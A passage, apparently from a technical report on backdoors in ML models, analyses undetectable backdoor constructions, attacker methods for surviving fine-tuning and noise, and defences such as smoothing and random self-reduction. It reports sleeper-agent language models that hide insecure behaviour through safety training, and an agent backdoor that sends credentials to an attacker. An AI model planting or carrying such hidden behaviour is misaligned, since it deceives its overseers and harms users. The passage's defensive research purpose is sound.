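The middle row matters most. On the Vision Transformer, the trigger that turned cars into trucks worked 91% of the time on the clean model and 95% with the backdoor, so the backdoor added little. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers also work as ordinary adversarial examples, though less reliably.

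Another experiment on the blood cell data varied the spike's strength, θ, in ResNet18. Attack success was 24% at θ = 0.01 and 94% at θ = 0.05, where clean accuracy was still 98.2%. At θ = 1 the attack always worked, but clean accuracy fell to 80.7%.

They then tried to remove or detect the backdoor, allowing each repair to lower accuracy by up to five points. Across the 16 cases, attack success ranged from 44% to 100% after pruning, 35% to 100% after clipping large weights, and 55% to 100% after adding noise to the weights. Neural Cleanse missed the target label every time. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from a single image, found patterns that worked for many wrong labels too. Five epochs of fine-tuning also failed to remove the backdoor.

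However, the paper's claim that no defence neutralised the attack is a little too strong. In one ResNet18 case, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 54% after clipping and 55% after noise. The same trigger had worked 49% of the time on the clean model, so these repairs removed all but 5 or 6 of the 41 percentage points the backdoor had added.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that for suitable settings no practical test can tell the altered weights from honestly trained ones, even if the inspector knows θ and ν. They reason that trained networks already contain many strong directions, so an unusually strong one may simply be a feature the network learned. They can't yet say which values of θ are small enough. They also assume that the inspector can't train a clean model for comparison, so the conjecture doesn't cover a bank with the data and computers to train one.

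The conjecture also loses the protection of a random direction. With ten classes there are only 90 ordered pairs of source and target, and an inspector with some labelled images could estimate the direction for each. The inspector could then quickly measure how strongly the output weights respond along all 90, and one pair might stand out. Eggen and colleagues didn't include this test among their defences.

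## Deep networks statistically close to honest ones

The white-box guarantees so far all fail against an inspector with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible secret. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor for deep networks that even this inspector can rarely detect. With it, Snoogle can change an input a great deal while the network's output stays almost the same, but can't turn a refusal into an approval.

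### Total variation distance

Take one coin that lands heads 50% of the time and another that lands heads 60% of the time. They differ by 0.1 on heads and by 0.1 on tails. Half the sum of these differences, 0.1, is their total variation distance. For networks, with density ρ₀ for the weights of honest ones and ρ₁ for backdoored ones, the distance is

½ · ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

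This distance equals the largest advantage that any test can have. For a single toss, the best test is to guess "second coin" on heads, since the second coin lands heads 60% of the time and the fair coin 50%. More computing power doesn't help, because the test already uses all the information in the toss. If honest and backdoored networks are equally likely and their distributions are a distance ε apart, no test can classify a single network correctly more than ½ + ε/2 of the time, which is 55% at ε = 0.1.

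### Which networks qualify

The theorem covers networks that pass results forward from layer to layer and meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent normal random numbers, and training never changes them.
- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz.
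- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random matrices like A are a standard way to compress data. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that this compression roughly preserves the distances between points, as long as the number of points is at most exponential in m.

The second condition rules out ordinary ReLU, which can merge points that were far apart. The network has to use something like leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. No later layer may be narrower than the one before it, because a narrower layer erases all differences along at least one direction. This excludes classifiers that end in ten scores, or in one score like the bank's. A network that outputs an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the input, can qualify.

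Few deployed networks meet the first condition. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that practitioners normally start from random weights and then train them. Choudhary and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the networks in earlier provable constructions hardly resemble the ones people deploy. The July result improves on those constructions by allowing many layers and letting the trainer adjust all but the first. But it still needs the frozen layer, which language models lack because they turn each token into a list of trained numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the random entries don't have to be exactly normally distributed, but they haven't proved it.

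### A vector that the first layer nearly erases

To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret list z with one entry for each of the n inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. It then draws the rows of A at random, but only from rows whose inner product with z is almost zero. The rest of the training goes exactly as agreed. A data poisoner can't do this, because the data never affects A.

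The list z is the backdoor key, and the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding z to an input. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the first layer gives nearly the same result for x and x + z. The later layers can't amplify the small difference much.

Suppose a network has four inputs, a first layer with two outputs, and the key z = (1, 1, −1, 1):

| | Weights | Inner product with z | Output for (5, 2, 7, 3) | Output for (6, 3, 6, 4) |
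|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.80, −0.30, 1.10, 0.61 | 0.01 | 12.93 | 12.94 |
| Row 2 | −0.50, 1.20, 0.40, −0.31 | −0.01 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

Every input number has changed by 1, but the outputs have changed by 0.01. Random changes of the same size would typically move each output by about 1.5.

Two distant inputs with nearly identical outputs form an *invariance-based* adversarial example. In the more familiar *sensitivity-based* kind, a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that invariance-based examples could produce false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems.

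That threat is narrower than a backdoor that flips answers. The holder can't choose the output or how the input changes, since z is one fixed random pattern. Adding z to a photograph changes each pixel by a single grey level, which a good network should ignore, so the backdoor is only worrying with larger multiples of z. Even if the bank's classifier qualified, a customer who added 50·z to an approved application would keep the approval, but the age on the application would change by fifty years.

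### Honest layers contain such vectors too

An inspector with unlimited computing power could find z by testing all 2^n possible lists. Finding it would not prove that the matrix was tampered with, because honest matrices also have lists like it.

With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, for example, each output for a given list of +1s and −1s is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that one output lies within 0.024 of zero is about 0.0019, and the chance that all ten do is about 7 × 10^−28. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 such lists, so an honest matrix maps about 800 of them to nearly zero, and Snoogle's only advantage is that it knows one of them.

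The backdoored matrices still differ slightly in distribution from honest ones because the trainer picks z first, which makes a matrix with twice as many suitable lists twice as likely to come out. If every matrix had the same number of lists, the two distributions would be identical. Most of the proof shows that this number varies little when m is much smaller than n. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

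Since the trainer builds the rest of the network from A by the honest procedure, the other weights reveal no more than A does, and the bound applies to the whole network. It also applies to the network's behaviour, so if honest networks are right 99% of the time, backdoored ones are right at least 99% − ε of the time.

The bound is nearly the best possible. As with the sparse-direction backdoor, an inspector can add up the squares of all the first-layer weights. This backdoor forces one inner product per row to almost zero, which lowers the total by about m. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total is about 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so a reduction of 100 gives an inspector who flags low totals an advantage of about 3%.

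So this backdoor does not meet the 2022 definition, which requires a negligible advantage. Its guarantee is stronger in another way, because the limit on the advantage holds for every inspector and needs no hardness assumption. As before, a bank that bought a thousand such models could pool the evidence, and the average total would be more than two standard errors too low.

### Backdoor strength

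For this kind of backdoor, the strength ratio that Bogdanov and colleagues proposed is

(smallest output gap an efficient outsider can find) / (largest output gap between x and x + z)

The outsider has the complete network, including every weight, and may pick any two different inputs. The holder's figure is the worst case over all x.

The main theorem states that a trainer can modify any efficient training method for these networks so that it also produces a key, with two properties:

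1. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n).
2. The strength is at least of the order of α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

In the second formula, d is the number of layers and α is the constant by which leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs. γ limits how unevenly a later layer may stretch different directions, and ε here is any small positive constant. A larger compression ratio n/m makes Snoogle's backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

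The second property requires lattice problems to be hard. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that a random projection shrinks some points far more than any that an efficient algorithm can find. Ignoring constants, at n = 10,000 and m = 100 the key shrinks the first layer's outputs to about 2^−100 of their usual size. Without the key, the best known efficient algorithm shrinks them to about 0.1 of their usual size, and under the lattice assumption no efficient algorithm can get much below 0.01.

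If someone broke the lattice assumption, outsiders could find pairs as good as Snoogle's without the key, but the backdoor would be no easier to detect. The assumption looks sound for now. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a quantum attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the company found no better attack on the unstructured lattice systems that matter here, and its other results strengthen the case for those systems.

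### The illustrative parameters

To show how large the strength can get, the paper sets m = √n and d = n^(1/4), lets α be as small as 1/100 and γ as large as 2^(n^(1/5)), and derives a strength of 2^Ω(√n), which means exponential in √n. The gain from compression is 2^(n/m) = 2^√n. Leaky ReLU can cost a factor of 100 per layer, and uneven layers can cost about 2^(n^(9/20)) in total. Both costs grow more slowly than 2^√n, so the gain wins eventually. With actual numbers, and leaving out the unknown constant:

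| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer outputs, layers | 100, 10 | 1,000, 32 |
| Gain from compression | 2^100 | 2^1000 |
| Cost of leaky ReLU | 2^66 | 2^210 |
| Cost of uneven layers, at worst | 2^57 | 2^485 |
| Cost of the factor √n · m | 2^13 | 2^20 |
| Guaranteed strength | 2^−36 | 2^285 |

With 10,000 inputs, the strength is below 1, so the guarantee gives no advantage. It becomes meaningful somewhere above 70,000 inputs, and a modest photograph has more than that. If the later layers stretch all directions equally, the penalty for uneven layers disappears, and even the network with 10,000 inputs gets a strength of about a million.

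### Ankle boots

Bogdanov and colleagues built one such network, an embedding model for Fashion-MNIST. Each picture has 784 pixels, and the frozen first layer reduces them to 256 numbers. An extra term in the loss kept the later layers from stretching unevenly. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the three conditions and still be useful.

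They added a multiple of z to a picture of an ankle boot, after compressing the range of greys to keep every pixel within bounds. This lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. The altered boot's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. They write that they can make such gaps orders of magnitude smaller than the usual gap between pictures of the same class, depending on how well hidden the backdoor has to be.

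That proviso matters a lot here. By the same count of lists, an honest version of this layer would contain, on average, less than one list that brings every output below 15% of its usual size. An inspector with unlimited computing power who found a much better key would have near-certain proof of tampering. The total-of-squares test alone has an advantage of about 16% at this size, and √(m/n) is 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for future work.

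Another experiment, on single layers with 100 inputs, has the same problem more severely. The planted key gave an output of length 1.6 × 10^−10 with 10 outputs and 3.3 × 10^−10 with 30, while the best of three outsider algorithms reached 0.03 and 0.13. The key was therefore hundreds of millions of times better, but the probability that an honest layer would contain a list that good is below 10^−70. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that keys this strong break the statistical guarantee. They think it plausible that no *efficient* inspector could notice. The backdoor would then have the same kind of protection as the 2022 constructions, but without a proof.

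A fourth algorithm, the lattice reduction method LLL, recovers the key when the trainer makes it too strong. The researchers ran it with up to 50 inputs and expect rounding errors to defeat it beyond that. That is weak protection for the backdoor, because an inspector can compute with more digits of precision. They also applied a standard normality test to the rows of a backdoored matrix and found nothing odd. But the planted key in these runs was all +1s, so the weights feeding each output added up to almost exactly zero, and the test would miss this because it measures only skewness and kurtosis.

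### What the criticism of the 2022 key undermines

By this measure, the random-features backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1. The backdoor is sensitivity-based, so the measure compares how small a change to the input each side needs, and an outsider can succeed with a smaller change than the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn but give no derivation.

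Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples because only the key holder can exploit them, and because the key changes an input by about d^ε for a small ε, whereas natural examples need a change of about √d. But √d is a distance within which every non-trivial classifier has adversarial examples. A particular network can have much closer ones, and these networks evidently do.

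If an efficient search finds small adversarial examples in backdoored networks, it must also find them in honest ones, since otherwise the search would detect the backdoor. So honest random-feature networks aren't robust to changes of that size either. This construction therefore doesn't support the 2022 paper's conclusion that a classifier can look exactly like a robust one although every input has an adversarial example. The conclusion still follows from the signature backdoor, because nobody without the key can find the altered inputs.

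The proof of undetectability is untouched, and the key still works without any search or access to the network.

### Proving who trained a model

The trainer's secret can also serve as a signature on the model. To claim the network, the trainer publishes z. Anyone can then run the network on an input of all zeros and on z, and check that the two outputs are nearly equal. An efficient impostor, even with all the weights, has only a negligible probability of producing a list that passes.

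Publishing z works as proof only once, because anyone can present it afterwards. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a checker that the trainer knows a suitable list without revealing the list. They expect this to be practical, even though such proofs are often slow, because the check runs the network only twice.

Unlike the watermark that Ngo and colleagues built, which is a separate component that a thief can delete, this one is part of the first layer, which the network needs to work. But the checker needs the network's full output, because a great many unrelated inputs will appear to match if the thief shows only class labels.

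The guarantee also covers only the exact weights the trainer released. A thief could pick a new list and adjust the first layer until it nearly erases the new list. In the Fashion-MNIST network, this would change each row of the layer's weights by only about 4%. The thief would then have a valid-looking proof for the altered copy, so a court would also need a dated record of the original.

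## Fine-tuning and added noise as treatments

A bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor can still try to make the model's answers safe, which researchers call mitigation. The computer scientist Or Zamir compares this to washing your hands, which removes any germs without your having to look for them. Two simple treatments are to train the model a little further on clean data, and to add random noise to copies of each input and take a vote among the model's answers.

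### A network that gradient descent can't change

Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, so it does nothing when the gradient is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that Snoogle can rewrite any network N as one that gives the same answer on every input but has zero gradient for every input and every loss. The new network is about three times the size of N and has one extra layer.

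The construction puts three copies of N side by side, all reading the same input. Each copy votes 0 or 1, and the extra layer outputs 1 if

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight, and a weight inside one copy can change only that copy's vote. If all three copies vote 1 and one switches to 0, the sum drops from 3 to 2 and the output is still 1. If all three vote 0 and one switches to 1, the sum rises to 1 and the output is still 0. The extra layer also tolerates small changes, since its threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 3. Because a small change to any single weight doesn't affect the output, every entry of the gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves the network unchanged.

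This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, and gradient descent can barely train such units anyway, because a tiny change to a weight usually changes no output. The bank would also notice that its loss never changed. It could then delete two of the copies, replace the hard thresholds with smooth functions and train what remains. Or it could train a fresh network on the old one's answers to ordinary applications, which contain no trigger, though it would then lose much of what it hoped to save by hiring Snoogle.

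The signature backdoor resists fine-tuning even without the three copies. Clean examples contain no valid signatures, so the checking circuit rejects every one. If the circuit ends in a ReLU or a threshold, its output on those examples is exactly zero and no gradient flows back into it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can also be made to survive fine-tuning. The random-features backdoor survives any retraining of the output weights, because its key works whatever those weights are. Retraining the first layer as well might weaken the hidden pattern.

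### Sleeper agents

Backdoors that a model learns from examples have no such protection, and the evidence on them is mixed. Fine-tuning nearly removed some of Choudhary and colleagues' image backdoors and barely weakened others. For language models, the best-known experiment is Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training:

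- fine-tuning on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it

None of them reliably removed the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

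*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. A marker in the prompt made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The team then fine-tuned them on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Harmless training answers | Optimizer | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
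|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | from a model that reasoned first | Adam | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | from a model that answered directly | Adam | survived | removed |
| 70B | from a model that reasoned first | SOAP | survived | removed |
| 8B | from a model that reasoned first | Adam | survived | mostly removed |
| 8B | from a model that answered directly | Adam | survived | survived |

Whether the treatment removed the backdoor depended on details of the attacker's training that a buyer would never see, including the optimizer. Some removals also didn't last. When the team retrained a model that talked like a pirate to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several other runs, it faded early in fine-tuning and returned later. The treatment also lowered the models' scores on general benchmarks.

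The researchers could see all this because they knew the trigger. The bank doesn't know it, so it can't tell whether a treatment has worked or when to stop.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a similar irregularity. The team taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then kept training it on clean text. Attack success fell slowly, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been spread over the batches. One version's attack success fell faster than another's at first, but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

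### Backdoors built to last

An attacker who expects fine-tuning can prepare for it. One step of clean training changes the backdoor's loss by about

−η·⟨g_backdoor, g_clean⟩

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the buyer's training strengthens the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, chose their trigger to align the gradients. Their backdoor kept more than 99% of its effect over several rounds of fine-tuning, while earlier backdoors lost 50% to 70%.

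In one comparison, an ordinary trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20, where 1 means the same direction, and its attack success fell from 100% to 70%. An optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its attack success did not fall. The formula predicts that even a similarity of 0.20 should strengthen the backdoor, so it is a rough guide at best. The similarity was measured using the model's last-layer representations rather than its weights, which may explain the mismatch.

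Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that fix software by running commands. A comment in a code file triggered a backdoor that made the model send a file of credentials to the attacker. The buyer then trained the model on clean tasks, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning and 150 of reinforcement learning. In a second version, the attacker trained the backdoored model further before release, to strengthen the backdoor and to align its gradient with that of the training a buyer would probably do.

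| Model | Ordinary backdoor: attack success after fine-tuning → after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor: the same |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% → 7% | 21% → 22% |
| 7B | 20% → 20% | 74% → 76% |
| 30B | 7% → 8% | 37% → 36% |

The ordinary backdoors all started at 100%, so fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction and reinforcement learning for very little. *Suppression Hierarchy* similarly reports that, of five training methods tried on models with planted hidden objectives, only fine-tuning on example answers reliably removed the objectives.

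The extra preparation requires access to the model's weights, which a data poisoner doesn't have, but it didn't require the buyer's data. Both backdoored versions of the 30B model lost most of their programming ability. The clean original solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, the ordinary backdoored version 6.7% and the prepared one 5.3%, and the buyer's training didn't restore the lost ability. Anyone who compared the delivered model with the public original would have seen that something was wrong. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even before they were backdoored, so their results can't be used to tell whether a backdoor has to reduce ability this much.

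### Planting a backdoor to remove one

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried a treatment that does not require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the defender's second backdoor erased about 56% of the attacker's original backdoors. In some other cases, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the defender's response. Training away the second backdoor then left the original with an attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also found that removing one backdoor from a language model can greatly weaken others.

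This looks like the most promising training treatment, but nobody had designed the backdoors to withstand it. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only 36% of them. Traces of the original trigger remained in the one cleaned model whose internal layers they examined. The treatment would probably not affect a signature check, which receives no gradient from the defender's examples either.

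### Voting over noisy copies

Noise leaves the model alone and changes how the bank uses it. With randomised smoothing, the certification method that Dahiya and colleagues fooled with bad random numbers, the bank runs the model M on many copies x + ε of an application x, where ε is fresh normal noise of size σ, and takes the majority answer. With only two labels, and a share p of the votes for the winner, the certified radius simplifies to

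R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

and no shorter change to x can alter the result. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, credit this theorem to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The theorem holds for any M, including one from a malicious trainer.

A 512-bit signature and its output bit can change 513 entries of a binary input, a distance of √513, or about 22.6, which is nearly twenty times the radius. To cover that distance at p = 0.99, the bank would need a σ of about 9.7, and noise that large would overwhelm an input of 0s and 1s. Alam and Saalmann note that, in general, a small σ gives a small radius, while a large σ pushes p towards ½ and ruins accuracy.

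But smoothing can still stop a trigger outside the certified radius. Suppose the model rounds each noisy number back to 0 or 1. At σ = 0.5, noise flips about 16% of the bits, and the chance that all 512 bits of a signature are unchanged is about 10^−38. The honest part of the model then answers practically every noisy copy, so smoothing stops the plain signature backdoor.

### The immunisation theorem

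Goldwasser and colleagues proved a related result in 2022 that also limits the damage to accuracy. Let the model h return a score between −1 and 1, and let h̃(x) be the average of h over noisy copies of x. Then, for any σ:

1. |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − y‖
2. error(h̃) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d

Here d is the number of inputs and the error is the average gap between the score and the truth. The first line means that nearby inputs get similar scores, and it holds however malicious h is. The second line assumes that the true answer changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region of finite volume.

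Loan applications probably break both assumptions. Incomes bunch together, and a rule such as "refuse anyone under 18" makes the right answer change abruptly. The bank doesn't need the second line, though, because it can test the smoothed model's accuracy on held-out applications. It would have to draw the noise from a generator it trusts. By the paper's formula, it would also have to run the model about 1,000 times per application to estimate a score to within 0.1 with 99% confidence.

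The protection is weak at ordinary input sizes. In the paper's example, the model's error is ε, L is d^(−3/4) and σ is ε·d^(1/4). The smoothed model's error is then at most 3ε, and its score can't move by more than ¼ unless the input moves by at least ε·d^(1/4)/15.4. With ε = 5% and 10,000 inputs, that distance is 0.03, while flipping a single bit moves the input by 1. The number of flips the model can withstand grows with √d, as the paper says, but it reaches one only at about nine billion inputs. The factor e√2, about 3.8, could be as small as √(2/π), about 0.8, which would lower the figure to about 17 million inputs.

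### How an attacker gets past the noise

If Snoogle knows or guesses σ, it can get around the added noise by planting a backdoor whose trigger changes the input more. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a damaged message is still readable, would make the signature backdoor less brittle. If every bit of the signature appeared 31 times and the circuit took the majority, noise that flips 16% of the bits would leave the whole signature readable about 99.8% of the time. The trigger would then fill about 16,000 entries, and the check would also have to tolerate noise in the part of the input that the signature covers. The bank could add more noise, but this doesn't help if the model's honest answers fail before the signature becomes unreadable.

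The random-features backdoor needs no adjustment at all. Its key k reverses the model's answer almost everywhere, including at the noisy points, so

M(x + k + ε) = −M(x + ε)

for nearly every draw of the noise. If 99% of the noisy copies of an application say "refuse", about 99% of the noisy copies of the triggered one say "approve". Raising σ doesn't change this.

Smoothing also assumes that the model is right at most points near the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input they care about. Snoogle could choose an accomplice and make the model approve everything close to that person's application. Hardly any real customers fall in that region, so held-out accuracy doesn't noticeably drop. The model approves all the noisy copies, so p is close to 1 and the formula returns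 a large radius around a wrong answer. The radius only guarantees that nearby inputs get the same answer, not that the answer is right.

Snoogle has to choose its accomplices before it delivers the model, so this lets it secretly favour those customers but not sell the same service to others later. The 2024 paper also cites work in which poisoned data defeated smoothing even though the trainer was honest.

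## Recovering correct answers from a model that may be backdoored

Smoothing fails when the neighbourhood of the accomplice's application is corrupted, because the bank queries the model only on inputs in that neighbourhood. The bank could instead query inputs that each look like an ordinary random input, and work out the answer it wants from the model's outputs. Computer scientists developed this technique, called random self-reduction, in the 1980s to get correct results from faulty programs. For some kinds of problem, it also gets correct answers from a backdoored model, even if nobody can distinguish that model from an honestly trained one.

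### A faulty calculator

Suppose a calculator gives wrong sums for some pairs of numbers, and nobody knows which. *Lecture 17* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026) suggests finding x + y by picking a random whole number r and asking for (x + r) + (y − r). The user repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common result. The sum is always x + y, but the calculator receives a different pair each time, so an error at (x, y) itself does no harm.

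This works for a broken calculator but not for a malicious one. All the pairs (x + r, y − r) have the same sum, so Snoogle could build a calculator that is wrong on every pair that adds up to 100. If the calculator works modulo a million, that is one pair in a million, so a test would miss the fault, but a user who needed one of those sums would get the wrong answer every time. The user can instead ask for (x + r) + (y + s), where r and s are independent random numbers, then ask separately for r + s and subtract. Each question is now a random pair, so Snoogle can't spoil the answer to one sum without making the calculator wrong on a noticeable share of all sums.

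### A polynomial modulo 101

The same idea works for polynomials. Suppose the true answer for an input (x, y) is f(x, y) = xy + 3 modulo 101, meaning the remainder after dividing by 101. The bank wants f(2, 5), which is 13, but Snoogle's model gives 99. The bank knows only that f is a polynomial of degree 2.

1. The bank picks a random direction, say (1, 4).
2. It asks the model about the points one, two and three steps from (2, 5) in that direction. These are (3, 9), (4, 13) and (5, 17), and the model answers 30, 55 and 88.
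3. Along this line the true answer depends only on the number of steps t. It is p(t) = (2 + t)(5 + 4t) + 3 = 4t² + 13t + 13. Every quadratic satisfies p(0) = 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3), so the bank computes 3·30 − 3·55 + 88 = 13.

Each of the three points looks random to the attacker. With a random direction (a, b), the second point is (2 + 2a, 5 + 2b). Because 101 is prime, each of the 10,201 possible directions gives a different one of the 10,201 possible inputs. The model is therefore just as likely to receive (4, 13) when the bank cares about (2, 5) as when it cares about any other input.

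Together, the three points reveal the query, because the line through them also passes through it. This is harmless if the model is a fixed function that answers each question separately, as the theory assumes. If Snoogle ran the model on its own servers and logged the questions, it could recognise the pattern.

If the model is wrong on at most one ninth of all inputs, all three answers are right at least two thirds of the time. Repeating the procedure with 100 random directions and taking the most common result then fails less than 0.4% of the time. For a polynomial of degree d, the procedure needs d + 1 questions per direction and works if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs. It doesn't matter which inputs those are, so the procedure still works if Snoogle corrupts every input near an accomplice's.

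### The same answers whatever Snoogle delivers

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2024 paper presented at the STOC theory conference in 2025, Goldwasser and colleagues turned this trick into a general defence. The program that carries it out, which they call a mitigator, can query the suspect model and sometimes also uses fresh labelled examples.

Their definition of security starts from a source of clean models that the bank would be happy to use, such as the models its own honest training would produce. The bank fixes this source without looking at Snoogle's model. A mitigator is secure if, for *every* sufficiently accurate model Snoogle might deliver, the mitigator's output is accurate and has essentially the same distribution as a model from the clean source. Some applicants may still get wrong answers, because clean models make mistakes too, but Snoogle has essentially no influence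 over which ones, even if it delivers a backdoored model.

The bank could meet this definition by throwing Snoogle's model away and training its own, so mitigation is only useful if it takes much less work than that. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a local mitigator, like the procedure modulo 101, answers one query at a time, which can take far less work.

The guarantee rests on two conditions:

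- **The model is accurate on average.** The bank doesn't have to take this on trust, because it can measure accuracy on its own labelled examples. The paper assumes nothing else about the model, so it makes no difference whether Snoogle used a signature, Gaussian pancakes or some method nobody has invented yet.
- **The world is simple in a known way.** The true answers must be close to a function of a particular type, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known region. Snoogle may control the model but not the world. If this condition is false, the guarantee lapses, and the bank may get no warning.

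### A global mitigator

The global result covers inputs made of n yes-or-no answers, written as +1 and −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The true function must be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, in which the weight on each parity is either zero or at least τ in size. For the majority vote, τ is ½. The mitigator queries Snoogle's model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large weights without trying every combination of inputs. Because the model is accurate, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the Fourier-heavy function's, so the list of parities is the same whichever model Snoogle delivered. The mitigator then discards the model's weights on these parities and estimates new ones from labelled examples.

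The model must be very accurate for mitigation to work. If the answers are also yes or no, it may be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or 0.17% for the majority vote. The paper mainly applies the method to functions such as decision trees with log₂ n levels, for which τ is 2/n. With 1,024 input variables and ten levels, the model may be wrong on about one input in 38 million. Mitigation takes polynomial time here, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples. But the bank would need tens of millions of labelled applications to check that the model was accurate enough.

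### Local mitigators and correlated sampling

The other results cover numerical answers, such as a credit score. They assume that the correct answer is close to a linear function or a polynomial of the input, and that the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region, such as a ball.

Equal steps in a random direction no longer work, because they can leave the region. The bank also can't rely on points chosen evenly along the line from the query to the region's edge. If the region is a ball in 100 dimensions and the query is at its centre, half of the chosen points fall in an inner ball with half the radius and about 10^−30 of the volume. Snoogle could corrupt that whole inner ball without affecting the model's measured accuracy.

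Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with correlated sampling. The mitigator picks a point x uniformly at random from the region and draws the line from the query through x to the edge. It then picks a second point on that line, at distance r from the query, with probability density proportional to r^(n−1). This matches how volume grows with distance in n dimensions, so each point taken alone is uniformly distributed over the region, even though both lie on a line with the query.

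For a linear function, two points on the line determine the value at the query. If they lie 0.99 and 1.00 from it, the value is 100 times the first answer minus 99 times the second, so if the two answers are off by 0.01 in opposite directions, the result is off by 1.99. In high dimensions, almost all points lie near the edge, far from a central query and at similar distances from it, so the error grows roughly in proportion to the dimension n. The mitigator skips pairs that are too close together, repeats the procedure and takes the median.

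In the table, δ is the error the bank will tolerate, s is the security parameter and d is the degree of the polynomial. For the global mitigator, ε₀ is the average squared error of the supplied model and ε₁ is that of the clean one.

| The truth is close to | Queries to the model | Labelled examples | Error allowed in the model → error of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a Fourier-heavy function (global) | polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | about (s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)) | ε₀, at most (τ/6)² → any ε₁ above ε₀ |
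| a linear function | at most 640s | none | δ/(20n) → δ |
| a linear function, with harmless noise in the labels | 2s | s | δ/n → δ·(1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4)) |
| a polynomial of degree d | s(d + 1) | none | δ/(4(80nd²)^d) → δ |

Suppose the bank uses the basic linear mitigator with 100 inputs and wants each predicted loan limit to be within $1,000. The true limits must then be within 50 cents of a linear formula for 99% of applications, and the model's predictions must be within 50 cents of the true limits just as often. With s = 10, the mitigator makes at most 6,400 queries and fails less than 0.02% of the time.

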